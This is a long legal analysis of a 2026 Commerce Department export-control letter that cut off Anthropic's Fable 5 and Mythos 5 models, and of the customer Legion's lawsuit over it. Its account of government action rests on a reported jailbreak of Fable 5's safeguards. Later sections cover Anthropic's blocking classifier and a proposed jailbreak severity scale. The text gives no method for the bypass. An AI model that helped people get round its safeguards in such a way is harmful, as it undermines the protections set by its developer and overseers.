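Treasury's sanctions rules are the biggest obstacle to treating the model's answers as protected. They exempt only "preexisting" informational materials, as Harvard Law Review puts it. Under the Iran sanctions, for example, an American company may sell an existing book to a customer in Tehran, but the exemption does not cover work that is not "fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction, or help in creating such work. If that rule applied to Fable 5, nearly every answer would fall outside the exemption, because Anthropic's servers produce each answer only after the customer asks.

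Treasury's rule did not apply directly, because Treasury wrote it for sanctions programmes, while Legion's developers were in Canada and the order covering them came from Commerce. Section 4813(b) refers to the exemption in the statute, which has no condition about when the material was created. Commerce would have had to persuade the judge to read Treasury's condition into the statute itself.

It had some legal precedent for that. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld Treasury's rule in the case of a chemical engineer who had marketed software to Iranian companies. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so a judge in 2026 would have had to decide independently what Congress meant.

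The statutory list is some evidence against Treasury's condition. Congress named news wire feeds in 1994, and a newspaper that subscribes to one is paying for stories that nobody has written yet. The TikTok injunctions likewise protected videos that users had not yet made. Treasury itself makes an exception for prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated magazines.

But unlike a magazine, which sends every subscriber the same issue, Fable 5 writes a different motion for each lawyer who asks. That is closer to commissioned work, which Treasury meant to exclude. The rule would not automatically have defeated Legion's claim, but the reasoning behind it would have made the claim considerably harder to win.

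### Source code as speech

The Berman Amendment protects some of the same interests as the First Amendment, and courts have already considered whether export controls on software violate freedom of speech. In the 1990s the government required a license to export encryption software, even just to post its source code online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, and Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, each sued.

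A federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999. It held that source code was expression and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In Junger's case, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the controls were lawful.

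EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls, argued in June 2026 that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns. The comparison works best for Fable 5's answers, which people can read. Weights are more like object code. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their own work, whereas Legion wanted to receive text from a company that was not a party to the case. Americans have some right to receive information, but foreigners abroad, such as Legion's developers, generally cannot claim First Amendment rights of their own.

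The panel in Bernstein's case objected that officials could refuse a license without clear standards or a firm deadline. That objection applies well to the letter, because Lutnick had given Anthropic neither.

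## Whether a customer could get the order reviewed and stopped

A judge would have asked whether Legion was entitled to sue before considering its arguments about exports, emerging technology and informational materials. Lutnick had addressed his letter to Anthropic, not to Legion, and Congress has barred the usual way of challenging BIS in court.

### Standing

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably relieve.

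Legion lost a product it was using, which is a concrete injury whether or not it threatened the company's survival. But that injury involved only Fable 5. Nothing suggests that Legion was in the vetted group with access to Mythos 5. Since a plaintiff needs standing for each kind of relief it seeks, a judge could have declined to consider the restrictions on Mythos 5.

The government could have objected that Anthropic caused the injury, because Anthropic switched Fable 5 off and the letter did not require it to cut off Americans. Gizmodo wrote that the company took the model down "voluntarily in a manner of speaking". The Supreme Court dealt with a similar objection in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), where ranchers challenged a wildlife agency's opinion that had led a different agency to restrict their water. The Court held that an injury can be traced to a government action that had a "determinative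 or coercive effect" on whoever directly inflicted the harm.

Legion could meet that test. According to TechRadar, Legion said in its complaint that Anthropic had to comply or face civil and criminal penalties. The day after the letter, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company had cut off all customers to ensure compliance. The timing also helps Legion, because Fable 5 was still running almost three hours after the deadline that officials had set by phone, and Anthropic turned it off only after the letter arrived. Legion hardly needed this evidence for the Canadian developers, because on Commerce's reading the letter barred Anthropic from serving them without a license.

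A ruling for Legion would probably have restored its access, even though a judge could not have ordered Anthropic to do anything. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged the approval of California rules that pushed carmakers to sell more electric cars. The Supreme Court let them sue, although the rules applied only to carmakers, because striking the rules down would probably increase fuel sales. Legion's case required a simpler prediction, since Anthropic had been selling it Fable 5 until the letter arrived and wanted to resume. Legion very likely had standing as long as the restrictions remained in force.

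### The exemption from the APA

A company that thinks an agency has exceeded its powers normally sues under the APA, and the judge then independently interprets the statute that grants those powers.

Congress exempted most export-control decisions from this process. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of the APA. Sections 553 through 559 cover rulemaking and hearings, and sections 701 through 706 are the entire chapter on judicial review. This wording was still in the Code in late March 2026, less than three months before the letter.

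The exemption has two exceptions, for civil penalties and for rules against joining foreign boycotts. Under the first, Anthropic would have been entitled to a formal hearing before BIS could fine it for defying the letter. That hearing would not have helped a customer that wanted Anthropic to obey the law and keep serving it.

Legion nevertheless included an APA claim, according to MLex, and published accounts of the complaint do not explain how it meant to overcome the exemption in section 4821. It could have argued that Commerce was not exercising a function "under" ECRA if ECRA did not authorise the letter. But nearly every plaintiff who says that BIS exceeded its powers could make the same argument, so accepting it would leave the exemption with very little effect. The federal appeals court in Washington, whose decisions bind the court where Legion sued, applied the exemption to two such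 plaintiffs in 2022.

The IEEPA claim offered another route to review, because that statute has no similar exemption. Judge Nichols could review the TikTok restrictions under the APA in 2020 because Commerce had imposed them under IEEPA. If the government had defended the June letter as an exercise of emergency powers, Legion could have asked for the same full review. But Lutnick had cited only ECRA, and the government's lawyers had good reason to keep relying on it.

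The exemption did not cancel ECRA's own requirements. Section 4817 requires a comment period for identifying emerging technologies, so Commerce could not avoid it by pointing out that the APA's rulemaking procedures do not apply. Legion's difficulty was getting a judge to enforce that requirement.

### What a court can still review

Section 4821 does not bar constitutional claims. It mentions only the APA, and the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court. Legion apparently did not make one, and the obvious ones it could have made were weak.

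Legion could have argued that the government took away its contractual right to Fable 5 without a hearing, violating the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. But in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), residents of a nursing home claimed a right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, and the Supreme Court ruled against them because the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. Legion was in much the same position as the residents. A First Amendment claim would have depended on its American employees having a right to receive Fable 5's answers, and no court had recognised such a right.

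The other surviving route is ultra vires review, which is older than the APA. The judge asks only whether an official has plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave him. In the leading case, *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), a federal labour board had put professional and other employees in one bargaining unit. Congress had said the board "shall not" do this unless most of the professionals voted for it, and the board had held no vote. The Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit, even though Congress had provided no way to bring one, because the board had done what the statute expressly forbade.

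Ultra vires review may also have been Legion's way around sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. The APA gives that consent for lawsuits that do not seek money, but in a section that ECRA excludes. Courts have long allowed lawsuits against an official who exceeds his legal powers, on the theory that he is no longer acting for the government. So it helped that Legion had sued Lutnick as well as the United States.

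#### FedEx and the cotton mill

FedEx brought this kind of claim against Commerce. BIS had accused it of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and other equipment without licenses to a French company and a Pakistani nuclear institute, both on the list of foreign parties to whom exports are restricted. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle and then sued, arguing that Commerce could not punish a courier for helping with an illegal export unless the courier knew about it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022).

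FedEx argued that because Congress had taken away only APA review, the court should use a more ordinary standard. The judges replied that this would recreate the lawsuit Congress had ruled out. A plaintiff must show that the agency "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand", and ordinary legal mistakes are not enough.

The result also affected companies like Legion more directly. Suppose Anthropic had restored Fable 5 for Americans only, and someone at Legion's San Jose office had passed the model's answers to a colleague in Canada. If Commerce was right about what counts as an export, Legion might have faced a civil penalty even if nobody at the company knew it needed a license.

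Eleven days after the FedEx ruling, the same court decided the case of Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang. Commerce had put the company on its restricted list in 2020, saying it used forced labour by members of Muslim minorities, which Changji disputed. Changji asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing that ECRA directs Commerce to list foreign parties for reasons such as terrorism and weapons proliferation, and that human rights appear only in a different part of the statute.

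In the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Gregory Katsas set out three requirements. Congress must not have expressly ruled out all review, the plaintiff must have no other way to get its claim reviewed, and the agency must plainly have exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. Changji failed the third requirement. Katsas found that section 4813(a)(16) of ECRA lets the Secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out the statute, unless the law prohibits it, and that nothing in ECRA prohibited listing companies for human rights abuses. The court therefore refused the injunction.

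Katsas added that courts owe the executive branch extra deference on statutes about foreign policy and national security, which makes an already demanding test harder to meet. He also doubted that a plaintiff can use ultra vires review to challenge an agency for breaking its own regulations, since such review exists to enforce limits set by Congress.

#### The Supreme Court's confirmation

Both 2022 decisions compared ultra vires review with *Chevron* deference to agencies, a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Moloney (2025) worried that the courts' rollback of agency power could endanger an agency like BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security".

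Legion could have tried to turn that worry into an argument for stricter review, but an earlier Supreme Court decision made that difficult. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) concerned a license the commission had given a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. Texas and a local landowner challenged it, and a lower court threw out the license. The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. It held that neither challenger could use the ordinary review statute, because neither had been a party to the licensing proceeding, and it refused to let them use ultra vires review instead.

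Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that such review is available only when an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition, because otherwise plaintiffs could use it to evade Congress's limits on lawsuits. In his view, the challengers had presented an ordinary argument about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim. He said such a claim is "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game, repeating a comparison he had made years earlier as an appeals judge.

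Legion had one advantage over those challengers, which was that BIS had held no proceeding for a customer to join. Texas could have asked to join the licensing proceeding and gone to court if the commission refused. In the FedEx case, the government had also stopped disputing that ultra vires review is possible under ECRA and that the statute offers no alternative. A court would therefore probably have reached the question of whether the order violated a clear prohibition.

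### Legion's arguments under the strict test

The strict test would have changed which of Legion's arguments were worth making. On an ordinary reading of the rules, its strongest argument was that using Fable 5 over the internet is not an export. But most of the support for that argument comes from BIS's regulations and advisory opinions, and Katsas doubted that breaking regulations is enough to meet the test. ECRA has its own definition of "export", but the definition lists what the word "includes", which leaves Commerce some room to interpret it. A court could decide that Commerce's reading was mistaken but not a plain violation of a prohibition.

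Under the APA, a judge could reject a plausible reading of the law in favour of a better one, but under ultra vires review the government usually wins if its reading is plausible. That difference matters here because Rozenshtein, who had called the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic "legally dubious", described the legal basis for the Commerce order as "facially plausible" on 15 June, before the letter became public.

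Legion's argument about the country list in the military-intelligence rule has the same weakness. The list is in a BIS regulation, so Legion could have been right that it doesn't include Canada and still have lost.

The argument about emerging technologies is somewhat stronger, because Congress itself required agencies to identify a technology through a process with public comment. Commerce would have answered that this requirement limits only what it may do under section 4817, and that it could still use the general power Katsas relied on. Legion could have replied that Congress would be unlikely to set out a detailed process if the Secretary could skip it by citing a catch-all provision. Changji lost with a similar argument about specific and general provisions, but it relied on the statute's silence, whereas section 4817 expressly states which technologies it covers.

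Section 4813(b) fits the test best because it expressly forbids Commerce from using ECRA against the informational materials that IEEPA protects. Like the prohibition in the labour case, this one is in the statute itself. The general power could not justify the letter either, since it covers only actions that the law does not otherwise prohibit.

But the prohibition must also clearly apply, and no court had decided whether a model's answers are informational materials. The argument that they are has serious problems, particularly because Anthropic produces each answer only after a customer asks for it. A judge who thought Legion was probably right could still have found the question too debatable to call Commerce's mistake plain.

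Legion was therefore likely to lose on all its statutory claims, even though several were stronger on the merits than the government's arguments. Harvard Law Review concluded that the letter's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain", and this uncertainty favours the government here.

### How judges treated the Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Two rulings in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon show how much depends on the statute a company can sue under. Both came after Legion dropped its case.

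The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

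Lawfare explained that the two laws have different procedures. Section 3252 of title 10 lets the Pentagon act alone and without notice, and it bars judicial review if the government limits disclosure of its decision. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 involves an interagency council, normally gives the company 30 days' notice, and sends any challenge straight to the D.C. appeals court. Section 3252 defines the risk as an "adversary" sabotaging a system, while the 2018 act's definition covers sabotage by any person.

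#### The ruling in California

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but found that its conduct contradicted its explanation.

The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models the military was using. By August the government had largely abandoned that claim, because Anthropic had no such access. The government also conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that criticised it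 in the press.

Lin contrasted this with officials' other actions at the time. Days before declaring Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. Immediately after the declaration, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic and wrote that the two sides were "very close". She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied it due process. She also found that the decision violated section 3252 and the APA.

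Anthropic lost one claim, that the government had acted ultra vires and violated the separation of powers. That claim differed from Legion's, but the comparison is relevant because Lin enforced the limits in section 3252 through the APA, which Legion could not use.

The APA also affects what evidence a court sees. In an ordinary APA case, the agency has to produce the record behind its decision, which is how the four-page memo became so important. Legion might never have obtained an equivalent record from Commerce. Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July that the government makes "its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models", according to S&P Global. In an ultra vires case, a judge could uphold the letter without reading any such assessment.

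Legion also could not easily have argued that the Commerce letter was retaliation against Anthropic. The right not to be punished for criticising the government belonged to Anthropic, and courts seldom let one company assert another's rights. There was some evidence of retaliation: Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Hegseth had celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon was right to expel Anthropic. Anthropic could have raised the claim itself but chose not to sue over the letter.

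#### The ruling in Washington

Anthropic did worse in the D.C. appeals court, which refused on 8 April to suspend the Pentagon's decision while reviewing it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The court called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed it against interfering in how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

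On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Katsas, who had written the Changji opinion, also wrote this one. He found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, but it almost certainly meant "did not", since the argument as reported would support the majority. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

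The two rulings are easier to reconcile than their results suggest. Lin was also considering a ban on contractors' non-military dealings with Anthropic, whereas the decision before Katsas concerned the Pentagon's own procurement. But Lin tested the government's account of the danger against its conduct, while Katsas largely left the assessment of the danger to the Secretary. Legion had sued in Washington, where Katsas's approach is binding.

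| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain act | ECRA, for the 12 June letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Pentagon alone | The Pentagon, with an interagency council involved | Commerce alone, according to Kessler |
| Notice to the company | None | Normally 30 days | None |
| Review in court | Ordinary review, unless the government limits disclosure | Direct petition to the D.C. appeals court | Constitutional and ultra vires claims only |
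| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Anthropic lost, with a rehearing request pending | Apparently no ruling |

Anthropic lost in Washington even though Congress had given it a direct right to challenge the decision there. Legion had no such right under ECRA and would have faced a stricter test.

### Stopping the letter before a final ruling

Legion could not wait for a final ruling, so it planned to ask for a preliminary injunction. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Courts largely treat the last two requirements as one when the government is the defendant.

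Legion would probably have failed at the start because it was unlikely to win under ultra vires review. The D.C. Circuit refused Changji's request for that reason alone.

#### Irreparable harm

Legion used the word "existential" for a legal reason. In *Wisconsin Gas Co. v. FERC* (1985), gas companies asked the D.C. appeals court to suspend a federal regulator's orders about the minimum bills that pipelines could charge. The court refused, holding that losing money is not normally irreparable harm, since a court can usually award compensation later. A recoverable loss qualifies only if it "threatens the very existence of the movant's business". The harm must also be certain, serious and close at hand, and the plaintiff must support it with evidence.

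Legion wrote its complaint to meet that standard. Bloomberg quoted the complaint as describing an industry "defined by continuous access to the most capable models", which made losing a single new model sound like a threat to the whole company. According to Mealey's, Legion asked the court to restore access to prevent the destruction of its business.

It would have been hard to prove. Legion had lost Fable 5 but could still use other models, and scenarica wrote in *The Kill Switch* that Anthropic was moving users to its older ones. The government could also have quoted Legion's March press release about a law firm that finished an estimated two weeks of drafting in two days. Legion's product had done that with older models, so it was unlikely to collapse after losing one that had been available for three days.

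To overcome this, Legion would have needed specific evidence. It could have shown how many months of cash it had left, produced letters from customers who were leaving, or tested the same drafting tasks on Fable 5 and the older models. It might also have shown that it had already rebuilt its product so that it would not run on any other model. None of the published accounts of the complaint mentions such evidence, though Legion could have supplied it later with its request for an injunction.

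Legion had a second argument, that its losses were unrecoverable. Sovereign immunity would have barred it from suing the government for lost profits, so even a complete victory would not have compensated it. Some judges in Washington treat unrecoverable losses as irreparable, but generally still expect the losses to be severe. Under this argument, Legion would not have had to prove that it was about to go out of business, but it would still have had to prove serious damage.

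Legion's claim about the speed of AI progress points to a real problem with the *Wisconsin Gas* test. A company that always works with last year's models may decline gradually, without clearly facing ruin in any one month. But a preliminary injunction covers only the period before the final ruling, perhaps a year, and Legion probably could not have shown harm severe enough in that time to meet the test.

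#### The public interest

Commerce would have asked the judge not to overrule its assessment of a national security risk for the sake of one small company. The April ruling would have supported that request. Potential losses in the billions had not outweighed the Pentagon's concerns in that case, so Legion's smaller losses were unlikely to outweigh Commerce's.

Rozenshtein recalled that days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model that presents "unacceptable risks". Commerce could have cited that statement in its support, but Amodei also wanted an outside assessment first and protection against arbitrary decisions, and Commerce had provided neither.

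Legion could have argued that the April ruling concerned military purchases during a conflict, while the letter took a commercial product away from the general public. Most of those who lost Fable 5 had no connection with any foreign intelligence service. Rozenshtein also thought that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave the government its own reason to want it ended quickly. These are good policy arguments, but a judge in Washington would probably still have let Commerce weigh the competing interests unless Legion could show that the official account of the danger was false, as Lin found in California.

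#### Who an injunction would have covered

The APA exemption would have limited the relief Legion could get even if it had won. Lin could cancel the Pentagon's decision for everyone because the APA requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency actions. Without the APA, Legion would have had to rely on an ordinary injunction. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that such an injunction should generally go no further than needed to give the plaintiff complete relief.

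A judge might therefore have limited relief to barring Commerce from penalising Anthropic for serving Legion. Legion could have replied that Anthropic was unlikely to run Fable 5 for one small customer, so complete relief for Legion required suspending the license requirement for all the model's users.

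## How the order was lifted and the case ended

Commerce lifted the license requirement in two steps, on 26 and 30 June, so Legion did not need an injunction. The second step came a week after the company sued.

### Mythos 5 returns to a short list

The order "touched off intensive talks toward a resolution", according to Fortune (2026), but both sides have described those talks only in general terms. Anthropic wrote that it spent the two weeks reviewing the Amazon report with the government and Amazon. It said it had also been working for ten weeks with Commerce, the Treasury and White House offices on the approach behind Trump's June executive order. If so, Anthropic and Commerce were in regular contact well before Lutnick sent the 12 June letter.

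On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He said the company's engagement had "yielded significant progress", and he dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Every other organisation still needed his department's permission. He changed nothing for Fable 5, so Legion's position was the same as when it sued.

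The more dangerous model, Mythos 5, therefore came back first, which makes sense if the worry was who might get hold of it. Commerce could name each organisation that would use Mythos 5, whereas anyone with a credit card could use Fable 5. The approved organisations were American, and Anthropic was still asking the government to approve the rest of its Glasswing partners, some of them foreign.

Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed, according to Axios. He noted Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases for both models, but did not say what that involved. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, described the two weeks of work as protecting both national security and America's lead in AI, according to Fortune.

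### Fable 5 returns to everyone

Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions in a letter on Tuesday 30 June (Asokan, 2026, *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*), 18 days after the original order. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, though Anthropic promised to restore their access as quickly as possible.

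Lutnick announced on X that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). "Approve" is a strange word because neither provision he had cited on 12 June gives Commerce a say over whether a company may sell a model to Americans at home. It fits what happened better than it fits the law, since Anthropic had been unable to sell Fable 5 to anyone until he was satisfied.

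Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, and government researchers had tested it. Axios noted that it was still unclear what the company had done about access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's own description mentions no nationality check, and the company offered Fable 5 to users "globally". A Russian military intelligence officer posing as a Canadian could presumably have opened an account as easily on 1 July as on 12 June.

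That is awkward for Commerce, because Lutnick's legal basis for acting immediately was the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. Commerce could answer that a better-guarded model is less useful to a spy, so the risk had fallen to an acceptable level. That answer is coherent, but it also suggests that officials were mainly worried about how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, and used a rule about military intelligence because it was the quickest available.

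The classifier is an even weaker explanation for lifting the controls on Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies without Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic relies on vetting the model's users instead. On 30 June, after Commerce had lifted the controls, Anthropic wrote that it would "continue to coordinate with the government" before giving Mythos 5 to more partners. The government therefore kept some influence over who got the model after dropping the license requirement.

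### The dismissal

Legion dropped its lawsuit in July. On 31 July its lawyers at Spencer Fane pointed to a Law360 article headlined "Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted", and said the dismissal followed the return of international access.

The timing suggests that Legion ended the case by filing a notice of dismissal. A plaintiff in federal court can do this without asking the judge or the other side until the defendant serves an answer or a motion for summary judgment (a request to decide the case without a trial). The government had until late August to answer, so Legion could probably still dismiss the case on its own. A first notice of this kind is "without prejudice" unless it says otherwise, which means the plaintiff may bring the same claim again.

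A judge probably did not rule on anything important. When Legion filed its complaint, it had only signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which removed the reason for an injunction. Spencer Fane's notice mentions no ruling.

Legion got Fable 5 back, but probably no money. It had sued to cancel the letter, and sovereign immunity would have been an obstacle to a claim for lost profits. Small companies that prevail against the government can sometimes recover their legal fees under the Equal Access to Justice Act if the government's position was not substantially justified. But the Supreme Court held in *Buckhannon v. West Virginia* (2001), a case about a similar fee law, that a plaintiff does not prevail merely because the defendant changed course after being sued. To recover its fees, Legion would have needed a judgment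 or something like it.

There is also little reason to think the lawsuit led Commerce to change course. Anthropic's talks with the government began well before Legion filed, and the company's timeline does not mention Legion. The pending case may have given officials another reason to settle matters quickly, but three days after the filing Lutnick was already easing the restrictions, based on two weeks of work.

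Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case "was never just about Legion". She saw the real issue as an agency's power to cut companies off from commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Her complaint about process is the strongest legally, because Congress required Commerce to follow one before controlling an emerging technology. Her complaint about evidence is slightly overstated, since the government had the Amazon finding and the dispute was over what it proved. Anthropic had some hours of phone calls as warning, but Legion had none.

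### Whether the case was moot

If Legion had continued the lawsuit, the government would almost certainly have asked the judge to dismiss it as moot. A federal court can decide a case only while the plaintiff still has something to gain from winning. By early July, Legion appeared to have nothing left to gain, because it could use Fable 5 again in San Jose and Canada, and there was no license requirement left to cancel.

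Courts make two exceptions that Legion could have tried.

#### A defendant who stops voluntarily

A defendant ordinarily can't end a lawsuit just by stopping the challenged conduct, since it could start again once the case was dismissed. The defendant has the heavy burden of showing that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur.

The most useful precedent for Legion was *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued because the government had put him on the No Fly List, which bars people from boarding flights to, from or over the United States. The government took him off the list while the case was pending, and later declared that he would not go back on it "based on the currently available information". The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough to make the case moot. The government had not said why it listed Fikre, so nobody could tell whether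 it would list him again if he did the same things. The Court also said that government defendants have to meet the same standard as private ones.

Commerce had promised less than the FBI did. On 26 June, Lutnick expressly reserved the power to adjust the restrictions if circumstances changed. He later withdrew them altogether, so the reservation was not his final statement on Fable 5, but Commerce could issue another letter without having reserved the power to do so. In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, was still defending the June decision before Congress.

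The government's best answer would have been that the letter responded to one reported bypass of one model, and that Anthropic had since blocked that bypass. Legion would suffer the same harm again only if Anthropic released another model, someone raised another alarm, and Commerce responded in the same way. In addition, the government had singled out Fikre personally, whereas Legion was one of very many customers.

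Legion could reply that the chain is shorter than it looks. Anthropic releases new models every few months and concedes it probably cannot prevent jailbreaks completely. Commerce had never said it would handle the next jailbreak differently. Because the burden is on the government, Legion had a good chance of keeping at least part of its case alive on this ground.

#### A harm too short to litigate

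The second exception applies if the plaintiff shows that the measure ended too soon to be litigated fully and that there is a reasonable expectation that the same plaintiff will face it again.

Eighteen days is too short to complete judicial review. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), a dispute over government contracts, the Supreme Court considered even two years too short. But the D.C. appeals court asks whether measures of the same kind are typically brief, and Lutnick's first letter, which had no end date, might have stayed in force for years. Commerce ended it by choice, which is the situation the voluntary-cessation rule is meant for.

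The same court also expects plaintiffs to try to keep their cases from becoming moot. In *Newdow v. Roberts* (2010), atheists challenged the prayers at a presidential inauguration, lost their request for a preliminary injunction, and did not appeal. The court refused to apply the exception to that ceremony. A judge might have excused Legion for not getting an injunction in a single week, but would have been less likely to do so if Legion had never asked for one.

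Here Legion would also have had the burden of proving that a repeat was likely. It would have done better to rely mainly on Commerce's voluntary change of course.

#### What Legion would have gained by going on

Even if Legion had won on mootness, it would have gained little. The judge could no longer restore its access to Fable 5. Legion could have asked for a declaration that Commerce had no power to control remote use of a model, or for an order barring future letters. To get either, it would still have had to meet the strict ultra vires test, and it would probably have failed.

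A defeat could also have hurt companies other than Legion. If the D.C. appeals court had held that Commerce did not plainly exceed its powers, the department could have cited that decision the next time it wrote to an AI developer. Legion was a small company that had its product back, so it had little reason to pay for a lawsuit that carried that risk.

### Whether Legion could sue again

The case ended in a voluntary dismissal, without a ruling on whether using a model from Canada is an export, as Commerce claimed and Legion disputed. Nothing that happened in the case binds later judges.

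The dismissal was probably without prejudice, in which case Legion can file the same claims again, generally within six years. If Legion then dismissed them by notice a second time, that would normally count as a loss on the merits.

However, the right to refile is more limited than it sounds. The two exceptions to mootness apply only to a case that is already pending. A new lawsuit needs standing on the day it is filed, which for a future harm means a threat that is real and close. The Supreme Court pointed out in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) that the risk of a defendant repeating its conduct can be too speculative to support a new lawsuit but still enough to keep an existing one from becoming moot. Legion gave up that advantage when it dropped its case.

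In practice, Legion would have to wait for another order. If Commerce sent Anthropic a similar letter about Fable 5's successor and Legion's Canadian developers lost access, Legion could sue the next day, reusing most of its old complaint. It could request a preliminary injunction at the same time, with evidence of how the first shutdown had harmed it.

### Requests in place of orders

While Commerce was easing the restrictions on Anthropic, the government was already using a gentler method with Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. In late June, OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, first released it only to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) also reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI complied with the government's reviews but said they were not sustainable, according to Axios.

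The voluntary reviews under Trump's executive order of 2 June, described in HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), were supposed to replace such improvisation with a regular procedure. The executive order gave federal agencies until August to create standard tests of the security risks of new models and a formal process for assessing what those models can do in cyberattacks.

Anthropic made its own commitments when Fable 5 came back. For models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and to assign staff to work with them. It also promised to tell the government about serious jailbreaks, share its fixes for independent testing and set aside computing power for government research. These promises fit Reddie's observation a few days earlier that companies were becoming "de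 facto gatekeepers" for technologies of strategic importance.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

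On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria, since weaker models found the same flaws and the bypass unlocked only routine defensive work. A shared scale might have helped on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive described the finding to officials by phone. But it might not have settled the argument, because officials were worried about what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, and the first criterion measures only what a particular jailbreak has already unlocked. Anthropic would also benefit from a scale that treats most jailbreaks as minor.

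The more the government relies on voluntary requests, the less useful a lawsuit like Legion's will be to customers. When Lutnick threatened Anthropic with penalties, Legion at least had an order to challenge. If OpenAI delays a model because an official asked it to, there is no license requirement for a court to cancel, and the government can say that the company made its own decision. A customer would have to prove that the request was really a threat, which would be hard even though it is easier to believe after June.

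Commerce could also go back to sending "is informed" letters. Just Security notes that the government does not make these letters public, so another developer could receive one without any announcement. Although a letter that shut down a popular product would be hard to hide, one that stopped a company from giving an unreleased model to a few foreign partners might stay secret for a long time.

Anthropic asked for something firmer than either method, writing that the rules should be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers".

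### The November rule on chips

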